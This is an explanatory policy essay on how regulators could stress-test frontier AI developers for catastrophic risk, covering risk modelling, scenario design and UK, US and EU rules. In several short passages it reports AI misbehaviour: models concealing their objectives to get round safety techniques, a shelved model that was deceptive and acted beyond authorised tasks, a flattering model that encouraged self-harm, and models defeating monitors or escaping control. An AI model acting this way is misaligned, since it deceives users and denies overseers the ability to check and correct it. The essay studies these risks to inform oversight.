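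Even a clear result wouldn't let a regulator use interest rates to tell whether investors feared a catastrophe or expected a boom. An earlier version of the study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), points out that "doom" and "bliss" have the same effect on asset prices, because money is useless to people if they are dead or already have everything they want. Higher interest rates would also raise borrowing costs equally for careful and careless developers, so markets could price the danger from AI correctly and still give no developer a reason to reduce it.

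### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's investors have been warned about catastrophic risk, so lack of information is not the main problem for them. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), the prospectus the company published on October 26, 2026 has 69,800 words on risk, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. In it, the company warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and tells investors that its models do a growing part of its research, including its safety research, and that misaligned behavior could undermine that work. The models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, in part by concealing their objectives, so the company may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. According to Nolan, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent.

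Three weeks later, investors paid $83 a share, above the expected range of $70 to $78, and the offering, which included some shares from existing stockholders, grew from 825 million shares to 980 million. The warnings may still have lowered the price, since nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without them. But an investor could have believed the warnings and still bought, because Anthropic's shares are no worse than other shares if humanity dies out, and in a lesser catastrophe the investor loses only the money invested. The warnings also protect the company against later claims that it misled its shareholders, so it has a good reason to be frank whether or not anyone acts on them.

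Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, makes the related complaint that the prospectus covers AI's risks to Anthropic's shareholders but not its risks to everyone else. Chakravorti proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on harm to other people. This would describe the right losses but would not make the company bear them. In the earlier example, a developer that learned the harm was twice as large did not change its behavior.

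The prospectus does warn of one private cost. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports the warning that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could hurt Anthropic's business even if its own models were not to blame. This gives each developer a reason to care about its rivals' safety, but it also weakens the incentive to invest in its own, since a company that pays for the best safeguards in the industry can still suffer for a rival's mistake.

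### Models that developers held back

Two recent decisions suggest that developers sometimes give up revenue for safety, which they would rarely do if they only followed the formula. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorized.

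OpenAI clearly bore a cost, but this case fits the formula fairly well. Businesses don't want an agent that lies to them and does things they haven't approved, so a developer that releases one can expect complaints, lost customers and perhaps lawsuits over ordinary harm. OpenAI could easily cover those losses. Its decision shows that a developer will act on a danger that also makes for a bad product. OpenAI also had a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on sale in November.

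Anthropic's delay is harder to explain by self-interest. On November 30, eleven days after its shares began trading, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted this, and no customers were seeking to return a faulty product. Anthropic had warned shareholders in its prospectus that it might delay, restrict or withhold a model, and that this could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

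The company also has more freedom than most to make such a choice because it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public's interests. Its managers say they care about the risk for its own sake, and the delay is some evidence that they mean it. But a six-week delay could also be a small concession to reassure regulators, and with $1.5 trillion at stake, even a purely selfish developer should spend several billion dollars a year on safety. The managers may have both motives, and an outsider can't easily separate them.

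The delay probably benefited the public much less than its length suggests. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and its competitors have not agreed to stop training. A developer that waits alone bears all the disadvantages of waiting, while most of the benefit depends on what other developers do.

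## Could a regulator write credible AI catastrophe scenarios?

A developer that would lose everything in a catastrophe gains little from learning that the damage would be twice as bad, but it might act on good evidence that the catastrophe is likely. An AI scenario built like climate scenarios would therefore have to connect something a regulator can measure, such as a model's skill at hacking, to the chance and size of the harm. Nobody can do this with much confidence yet. But a regulator can describe a plausible disaster, assume it has happened, and ask how well a developer's safeguards would work.

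### Seven links from a model to a loss

In the scenario at the start of this reference, criminals steal a frontier model and shut down hospitals and payment systems for two weeks. The scenario has seven links, each with a rough counterpart in the climate scenarios.

| Link | What the AI scenario needs | Closest climate input |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the model can do unaided | Greenhouse gas emissions |
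| Access | Who can use the model, and on what terms | Database of climate policies |
| Safeguard failure | How often theft or misuse gets past the controls | Maps of flood protection |
| Event | How often attackers try, and how often they succeed | Cyclone tracks since 1950 |
| Spread | Which hospitals, banks and suppliers fail together | Models of the world economy |
| Harm | Deaths and lost output | Damage function |
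| Loss | Who pays, and how much | Banks' credit models |

The best data are on capability. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) lists the results. GPT-4o, from 2024, averaged fewer than two steps, though with a smaller computing budget than later models. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, released two months later, finished six times out of ten.

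These results are much less solid than a count of tons of carbon dioxide. GPT-5.5 finished two attempts out of ten, which is consistent with a true success rate from 3 to 56 percent. Models also do better when testers give them more computing power, and the gains had not leveled off at the largest amount tried. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that the worst behavior testers find is a lower bound on what a model could do.

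Regulators know far less about access and safeguards. Anterola and colleagues start with the harm from a publicly available model and multiply it by a factor to estimate the harm if the model were released another way. The factor is below 1 if only vetted customers can use the model, and it can exceed 1 if anyone can download the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). These factors are the researchers' guesses. Better estimates would require data on how often identity checks let in the wrong people, how often users get around a model's refusals, and how well developers protect the weights, some of which may not be public. Climate modelers can at least survey a flood wall, and they don't have to account for an adversary trying to get around it.

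Data on events are also poor. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) explains that criminals publish very little, mostly about attacks that worked, and that victims often keep quiet or never notice the attack. This makes success rates hard to estimate even for ordinary cybercrime, and for an AI catastrophe there is no record at all.

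Researchers have started to model how an attack spreads. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) simulates a compromised AI supplier in an invented network of 60 suppliers and 220 banks. The most critical suppliers cause about eight times the average loss of mid-ranking ones, although they score only about three times as high on the model's measure of how critical they are. Leytes warns against reading any of the numbers as a forecast. The simulation also tests only the banks, so it doesn't show whether the supplier could have prevented the compromise.

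Once a regulator assumes an event, economists can estimate the harm and the losses with fairly ordinary methods. In 2023 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, put the cost of a hypothetical cyberattack on the world's payment systems at $3.5 trillion over five years. A bank could feed that kind of fall in output into its existing credit models. But nobody can estimate well how much more likely, or how much worse, such an attack becomes when an AI model does better on a test.

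### The missing damage function

An AI damage function would convert a test score, rather than a rise in temperature, into expected deaths or dollar losses a year. The climate function had a serious data error and a doubtful shape at high temperatures, but researchers could at least fit it to decades of data on weather and economic growth. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) say in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that data on harm directly linked to AI use are so scarce that any risk model is hard to check against experience.

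Experts don't agree on how to infer real-world impact from capability tests, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 specialists and reaches a similar conclusion about the field as a whole. It contrasts AI with nuclear power, where engineers in the 1970s could list the ways a reactor might fail, estimate the chance of each component failing, and combine the results. An AI model that people use for almost anything has no comparable list of parts and failures.

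A pilot study by SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, shows that experts can read the same score very differently. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), two groups estimated how much a model that could solve certain hacking puzzles would help criminals. One group thought this skill would be a significant advantage, while the other gave lower estimates, partly because few people know how to use such a model well. Participants also wanted to know whether the model could solve a puzzle every time or had managed it only once, which they couldn't determine from the score.

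### Event trees and expert guesses

Modelers deal with the lack of data by breaking a disaster into steps and asking experts about each one. An event tree starts with a first event, such as an attempted break-in, and branches at each later step according to whether it succeeds. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works back to combinations of causes, much like a reverse stress test. Both lead to a formula of the form

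expected yearly harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt gets through every step, and h is the harm from each success.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at an attack with three steps. The chances of success are 50, 20 and 10 percent, each assuming that the earlier steps worked. An attempt then has a 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1 percent, chance of success, so on average 10 attacks succeed each year. At $20 million each, the expected harm is $200 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the chance of completing the last step to 20 percent, 30 attacks succeed and the expected harm rises to $600 million, of which $400 million is due to AI.

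The formula can also show when AI adds little risk. Anterola and colleagues point out that some steps in biological misuse depend on physical materials or practical skill. While those steps remain hard, even excellent advice may change the total very little. But a model with too few branches can understate the danger. If an attacker has two independent ways past a step, each with a 10 percent chance of working, the chance of getting past it is 19 percent, but a model that includes only one of them would put it at 10 percent.

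SaferAI used this method for nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing to espionage by governments. For one of them, ransomware against small companies, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how each of the formula's ten factors would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given benchmark task. With five tasks per benchmark, each expert gave 50 best guesses, all with ranges and reasons. The experts discussed their answers in a workshop and then estimated again. The researchers combined the results by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values from each expert's ranges to produce a range for the total.

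For the other eight attacks, a language model simulated the experts. On the attack that both had assessed, the model's probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's.

In the simulations, AI raised the risk in seven of the nine cases. In the other two it appeared to lower the risk, partly because the language model gave narrower ranges than the original data and so cut off the worst outcomes. Murray and colleagues seem right to advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

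Their main argument for publishing numbers anyway is that experts can then see exactly where they disagree. This is an advantage over words like "significant", but the method can also hide disagreement. The modelers choose how to combine the answers, and experts who agree about every step may still disagree about the total. For example, a profitable kind of attack attracts more criminals, while heavy losses make victims spend more on defense. Some experts may take such reactions into account when asked directly about total damage, but they have nowhere to record them on a form that asks about one step at a time. A regulator could ask for estimates of both the individual steps and the total, and investigate when the two approaches give different results.

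### One estimate, and how wide it is

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives one of the few published estimates of a catastrophic AI risk. It covers only the risk that an individual or very small group deliberately starts an epidemic. The model multiplies factors such as the number of people able and willing to try, their chance of success, and the likely deaths. Righetti compares today's baseline with a future in which AI systems cross two thresholds for the practical help they give and developers add no further safeguards. The ranges in brackets are 90 percent intervals.

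| | Baseline | Thresholds crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of such an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. Their median for the second case was 0.6 percent a year, with a range of 0.1 to 3.3 percent. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the estimates aren't fully independent because the reviewers had seen Righetti's analysis.

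The top of Righetti's range for the yearly chance is more than 80 times the bottom, whereas economists who disagreed about the NGFS's damage function differed by a factor of about three. Even so, some decisions would be the same anywhere in Righetti's range. Righetti values the 12,000 extra expected deaths at about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million each. At the bottom of the range, a safeguard that halved the risk would prevent 600 expected deaths a year, worth about $5 billion. It would be worth buying anywhere in the range if it cost $1 billion, but at $50 billion it would be a bad purchase at the bottom, about break-even in the middle and well worth buying at the top.

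Anterola and colleagues reach a similar kind of conclusion about cybercrime. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to global losses. That estimate assumes a baseline of $500 billion, though the true figure could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and it excludes the benefits of AI to defenders. If defenders used AI to prevent three-quarters of the added harm from common, low-skill attacks, the estimate would fall to $30.7 billion. The researchers therefore claim with confidence only that the added harm exceeds $1 billion a year, which holds across the full range of baselines.

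Even this estimate is of little use for judging catastrophes, because nearly three-quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from vast numbers of small crimes such as phishing. When the researchers tried the same method on biological misuse, they found the evidence too thin to support a number. For AI systems that speed up AI research, they proposed a warning threshold based on how fast AI is improving, rather than trying to estimate harm.

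### Stories that a regulator could start from

The NGFS's scenarios began as a few sentences about policy, and plenty of narrative scenarios already exist for AI. In 2023 the UK Government Office for Science described five possible versions of 2030. They differ in how capable and safe AI is, who controls it, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. In one, advanced but unpredictable AI causes serious incidents, and in another AI disappoints its users. Civil servants can use these scenarios to check whether a policy would work in different futures, but the scenarios are too general for a developer to base calculations on.

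At the other extreme, *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, tells one story month by month. Chinese spies steal a leading American model, and AI systems take over most AI research. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the developer slows down and keeps control, and one in which AI kills nearly all of humanity. Separate forecasts of computing power and research speed support the story.

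The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, mainly reviews evidence on malicious use, malfunctions and AI's wider effects on society. A regulator could use it to check a scenario's assumptions, but would have to find the scenario elsewhere.

The format of *AI 2027* is probably the most useful for a stress test, because specific events lead to specific questions. A developer can say which of its controls would have stopped the spies in the story, but it can say little that is precise about a world of unpredictable AI. Each added detail makes a story less likely to come true, which is the usual criticism of this format, but that matters less for a test than for a forecast. The recession scenario in American regulators' 2009 stress test was also a single detailed path. A better reason for caution is that one small group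 with strong views wrote *AI 2027*. A regulator that adopted the whole story would spend much of its time defending those views, so it would do better to borrow individual events.

### A hundredfold change between tests

The Bank of England runs its capital test every two years. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that the length of software tasks AI can complete at a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person.

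A scenario that described what models could do at the start of a two-year cycle would be badly out of date by the end. The best public models can now do tasks of up to 27 hours. If that length kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow roughly a hundredfold in two years, to about 2,700 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. The trend may not last, and a hundredfold longer task doesn't mean a hundredfold greater danger.

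An AI scenario could go out of date while it is being prepared. The NGFS included policies announced by March 2024 in scenarios that it published that November. Eight months makes little difference to the climate, but at METR's rate, the length of tasks that AI can complete would more than quadruple in that time. One input to SaferAI's models was soon out of date. When the researchers ran them in late 2025, they treated completing 55 percent of tasks on one of their two hacking benchmarks as the state of the art. By July 2026, AI models could complete about 93 percent, and Anterola and colleagues rejected the benchmark because it could no longer distinguish between the best ones.

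Asking experts to look ahead may not solve this. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Most forecasters had underestimated progress, and the superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Their errors suggest that AI may cross certain thresholds sooner than a panel expects, but they don't directly undermine an estimate like Righetti's, which assumes that AI has already crossed them.

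A regulator could run the test whenever a developer has a much more capable model, rather than on a fixed date. It could also write a scenario that assumes the capability, for example that the model can complete the whole attack without help. Such a scenario doesn't go out of date when models improve, and the developer can't avoid the question by saying that its current model isn't good enough.

### Tests that don't need odds

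Insurers have long used scenarios without agreeing on their probability. Since the 1990s, Lloyd's has required its syndicates, the groups that underwrite its policies, to estimate their losses under a list of "realistic disaster scenarios", such as a hurricane in Miami or an earthquake in Los Angeles. Lloyd's specifies where the disaster strikes and how much damage it does, and each syndicate works out how much it would have to pay. If that amount is too large, the syndicate has insured too much property in one place, however likely the disaster is.

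This would suit AI quite well, since a regulator could specify the theft and the outage and skip the links with the worst data. But a developer would struggle to estimate the resulting harm, because it has no list of the people its model might hurt, whereas a syndicate can add up the losses on its policies. It would be better for the regulator to ask each developer about its controls and estimate the harm itself, using the same method for every company.

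A reverse stress test requires even less from the regulator. In the ECB's 2026 exercise on geopolitical risk, banks had to work out for themselves what could cause a large loss of capital. *Stress tests ΕΚΤ* (Προκοπίου, 2026) reports that the banks were broadly sound in solvency and liquidity. *ECB'den Avrupa bankalarına kritik uyarı* (Karaca, 2026) reports that they could write scenarios about war, cyberattacks and broken supply chains, but that the exercise revealed major gaps in their risk management and crisis planning. A supervisor can ask a bank to fix its crisis plan without knowing how likely a war is.

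*Crisis?* (Pielichata, 2026) reports that some banks concentrated mainly on tariffs when they were free to choose the scenario. An AI developer with the same freedom might choose a failure it has already prepared for, or one that would take ten unlikely mistakes in a row. The regulator could reduce this problem by fixing the outcome, such as criminals obtaining a stolen model, and asking the developer for several routes to it that have no step in common.

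Neither method puts a price on the risk. Grünbichler (2026), in *The ECB's geopolitical stress test needs a price*, argues that only a market could set the price of insurance against geopolitical losses, and no such market exists. The same is true of catastrophic AI risk. These tests can help a regulator decide what a developer should fix, but not what premium or tax to charge the developer for the remaining risk.

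### What one scenario might look like

The following sheet combines the two methods. The regulator specifies the event, as Lloyd's does, and the developer works backward to identify its causes. The details are invented.

- **Trigger:** Outsiders copy the weights of the developer's most capable model. The developer learns of it 14 days later, from a government agency.
- **Assumptions:** The thieves can run the model without any of the developer's filters, and it can carry out a long network attack unaided. Hospitals and payment systems in three countries fail for two weeks. Every developer uses these assumptions, whatever its own tests show.
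- **Questions to the developer:** Give three different ways the copy could have happened. Which control should have stopped each one, and when did someone outside the security team last test it? How quickly would you have noticed without the agency's call? What could you give the hospitals and banks on the first day that would help them recover? Which improvement would have made the most difference, and what would it cost?
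- **Outputs from the developer:** The time to detection in a live drill, a list of controls whose failure would be enough by itself to let the weights out, and a date and budget for fixing each one.
- **Output from the regulator:** An estimate of deaths and lost output, with and without each improvement.

The regulator could start with a simple estimate of lost output. If the three countries together produce $6 trillion a year, they produce about $230 billion in two weeks. If the outage stops a fifth of that and businesses later make up half of what they lost, the lasting loss is about $23 billion. Deaths would be harder to estimate, but health officials have some experience of hospitals losing their computers. The sheet contains no probability of theft, so the regulator can't turn the $23 billion into an expected yearly cost. It can still compare improvements by how much damage each would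 prevent once a theft had happened.

A drill is the most valuable part, because the developer can't do well just by describing how it would respond. The ECB's cyber test also made some banks actually restore their systems. Much of the rest of the test depends on honest answers, and a developer that knows the scenario in advance could prepare for this theft and neglect others.

### Failures that nobody has listed

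A more basic objection is that the worst AI failure may be one nobody has thought of, in which case no regulator can write the scenario and no developer can work back to it. There is some evidence that tests miss important faults, even fairly simple ones. In April 2025, OpenAI's pre-release evaluations reportedly failed to catch that an update had made GPT-4o agree too readily with users, and the model encouraged unhealthy behavior in some of them, including self-harm.

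The best reply is that a safeguard can work against a failure that its designers never imagined. A hospital's backup generator starts whether a storm, a fire or a hacker has cut the power. OpenAI had no scenario for a flattering chatbot, but it could withdraw the update, and did so within days. A regulator can therefore test safeguards against broad classes of failure, without listing every cause:

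- The weights are outside the developer's control.
- The monitoring system is off, or doesn't see what the model is doing.
- The model behaves well in tests and differently in use.
- A fault appears at the same time in every product built on the model.

For each class, the developer would have to show how it would detect the problem, what it could shut down or reverse, and how long that would take. Four classes won't cover every possibility, but they would cover far more than four specific scenarios.

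This works best when people can still intervene after something has gone wrong. A developer can withdraw an update from its own servers, but it can't withdraw stolen weights, and nobody can reverse a pandemic. It also works less well for loss of control, where the model may be trying to defeat the safeguard. Testers can play a hostile model, but a future model may find methods they wouldn't.

For such cases, a regulator should give more weight to controls that don't depend on predicting what an AI system will do. In a mathematical model of attackers and defenders who both use AI, Nagaraj and Lee find that removing a dangerous ability from a system altogether protects against attackers of any skill, while detection has to keep improving as the attackers do. For example, removing an AI agent's connection to a payment system prevents the agent from shutting the system down through that connection,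 however capable the agent becomes. An inspector can check whether the connection exists without a damage function or a forecast.

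## What can regulators already test and demand?

An inspector can check whether an AI agent is connected to a payment system only if the law or the company gives the inspector access. Financial supervisors already have such access to banks, and the Bank of England is preparing to test financial firms against AI. The rules for AI developers are newer and mostly require them to write up their own assessments.

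### Tests of banks against AI

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, says frontier AI is making cyberattacks and system failures a more prominent threat to financial stability. The Bank cites more sophisticated agents, stronger open-weight models (which anyone can download), and recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control agents, alone or in groups. It is also concerned about how companies are financing AI. Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that large technology companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, or about 8 percent of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings.

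The Bank will include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The test will examine how firms and the financial sector as a whole respond to AI-related disruption and restore services. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88 percent of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. A separate exercise in December will test how the authorities would coordinate during several AI-related incidents at once.

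Another exercise already includes a fall in technology shares. The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) describes a deep global recession, and more than 40 firms are working out how they would react, according to Reuters' *Bank of England tests resilience of private markets to severe global shock* (2026). British technology shares fall by 50 percent over two years, compared with 35 percent for the whole market. Software companies lose value partly because investors expect AI to disrupt their business. AI development slows because energy costs more and hardware is scarce. The Bank gives no separate figure for AI companies. The shock starts with a geopolitical crisis and affects AI more than AI contributes to it, and slower development would, if anything, postpone an AI catastrophe.

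Turmoil caused by AI is one option for the Bank of England's next system-wide exercise, according to a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), though one source said no decisions had been made. Officials are worried about a bubble in AI shares, weak cyber defenses, and trading agents that make a shock worse by all reacting to it in the same way.

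British lawmakers asked for AI stress tests in January 2026, in the Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026). They urged regulators to drop their "wait and see" approach, according to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026). In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected that description but agreed that stress tests were valuable. The Bank was already working on AI scenarios for its cyber tests, and on simulations with foreign counterparts to find out when trading agents would herd.

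All these exercises test financial firms, or the authorities that oversee them, and not AI developers.

In an August letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors, Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor and chair of the Financial Stability Board, called on countries to support "safe and responsible model release and deployment as a priority" (Financial Stability Board, 2026). He wrote that many countries have no system for managing the deployment of advanced models, Seers reported for Reuters. The board promised only to look at what it could do within its own mandate, which covers finance.

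### Testing the banks' suppliers

British financial regulators have some power over technology companies. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA then set and enforce resilience rules for the supplier's services to those firms (Linklaters, *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*, 2026). The supplier must test whether it could keep those services running through a severe but plausible disruption. If it breaks the rules, the regulators can censure it publicly or stop it from serving British financial firms.

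The Treasury Committee wanted the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026. The first four designations took effect on July 13 and covered units of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Five more followed in November, including BlackRock and Bloomberg (Wraight 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine. The Treasury could add them, since Breeden confirmed that an AI provider would qualify if its failure threatened financial stability.

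Designation would make OpenAI or Anthropic take part in something like a stress test, but the test would not address catastrophic risk. The rules cover only specific services to the financial sector and are meant to keep those services running. If criminals copied a model's weights, the developer's service to banks might continue uninterrupted.

### What California, New York and the EU require

Three laws apply directly to frontier developers. They identify the most capable models partly by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them.

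| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same companies | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations, and others that the European Commission designates |
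| Risk assessment | By the developer's own published method, including for internal use | The same | Model tests and an assessment of "systemic risks" |
| Who sees it | The public, and the state emergency office | The public, and the state's financial regulator | The Commission's AI Office; the public may get summaries |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

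*California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will contribute to a disaster that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The disaster must also happen in one of several ways, such as through help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. A fall in share prices does not count toward the $1 billion, so the law concerns harm to the public and not investors' losses.

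Each large developer must publish a framework describing how it identifies, reduces and governs these risks, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Before releasing a new model, it must publish a report summarizing its assessment. It must also assess models that only its own staff use and send a summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request. Assessing internal models matters for the stolen model scenario because thieves might well prefer a model that the developer considers too dangerous to release.

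New York's final version requires the same frameworks and release reports and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The main difference is who enforces it. The law creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers in the state and has long experience of examining banks. The department gains direct authority over large AI developers operating in New York, not just those in financial services, as Alston & Bird points out. The office can charge developers fees and write rules, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), and it shares enforcement with the state's attorney general. Its oversight begins in January.

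The EU AI Act is less specific about method. Most large developers fill in the details by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission accepts as one way to comply. The code's safety and security chapter requires a developer to always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each danger, the developer writes scenarios, tests the model, estimates how likely and severe the harm is, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must give the AI Office a report by the time the model goes on sale. Companies that don't sign the code, such as Meta, which refused in 2025, have to show in some other way that they meet the law.

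### No common scenario

None of the three laws prescribes a common scenario. The EU code comes closest, since it names the dangers and requires scenarios for them, but each developer writes its own scenarios. One company could assume that thieves need a year to copy its weights while another assumes a week, just as the two hypothetical airlines assumed different carbon prices.

The Commission could probably get around this without a new law. It can demand any information it needs to check that a developer is complying, so it could send every developer the same questions about the same theft. It can also run its own evaluation of a model and require access to the source code to do so. It has had enforcement powers only since August, so it is too early to know how far it will use them.

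New York's financial regulator has "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It is uncertain whether this authority includes setting a stress test scenario. A developer would argue that the law lets it choose its own method of assessment. The developer might also raise the free speech objection that succeeded against California's climate risk reports, although that ruling doesn't bind federal courts in New York.

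The state penalties are tiny for companies of this size. A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. According to Skadden, New York's legislature had wanted fines of $10 million and $30 million, which the same company would take in within a few hours. Publication may have more effect than the fines, because a false statement about safety could also lead to lawsuits from customers or shareholders.

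The EU could fine the same developer $1.5 billion. The safeguard in the earlier example costs $6 billion, so a developer that expected to be fined only once might prefer to pay the fine. But the Commission can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, which could cost far more.

All three laws mainly punish a developer for failing to assess, report or manage its risks properly. In California, for example, a developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own published framework, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise little. The ECB's fines for late climate assessments had a similar limit.

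### Proposals to block dangerous models

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published proposals for a federal law. OpenAI's, which came first, would require every frontier model to be evaluated by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) criticizes OpenAI's proposal because CAISI couldn't block a release and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. An understaffed agency would therefore only delay releases.

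Anthropic's proposal, published eight days later, would let the government block or delay a model that poses a catastrophic risk. Quartz describes the other main provisions:

- It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, by companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending.
- The developer would test each model for help with biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control and AI-accelerated AI development. At least one qualified independent evaluator would review the results, and the developer would publish a summary.
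- The developer would have to protect its weights and its training systems.
- Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

State laws would survive unless Congress passed something at least as strict. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that it was time to "go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation of AI". Such regulation would be a large change from President Trump's June executive order, which asks but doesn't require developers to give the government access to models before release.

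The bill that Anthropic then circulated in Congress looked weaker. Under the confidential draft, which Politico published on October 16, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a license, and the bill would override some state laws. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough."

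The word "imminent" may be the biggest problem, because a government lawyer would have to persuade a judge that an AI catastrophe was about to happen when nobody can yet estimate the chance of one to within a factor of ten. If a model's weights were poorly protected, the danger might not look imminent until someone had copied them. A rule requiring the developer to show adequate safeguards before release would be much easier to apply, because the developer has the information and would have to produce it. But an agency that could block any model on thin evidence could do a lot of damage, for example by favoring one company over another, and a court is a reasonable check against that.

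Even a stronger bill would depend on tests that don't exist yet. Khan notes that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI-accelerated AI development, and that under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would develop the methods with the companies it will test. Khan's objection also applies to Anthropic's proposal, because it covers the same two dangers. Khan also warns against overriding state laws before the federal replacement works, because there might be some years when neither applies. Khan suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government might do better to assess them itself than to build up an industry of private assessors.

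### Examiners by invitation

Some outside assessors already work inside the companies, without any new law. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. It likened them to resident bank examiners, the government officials who work full-time at large American banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

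OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It has agreements with four organizations that study AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

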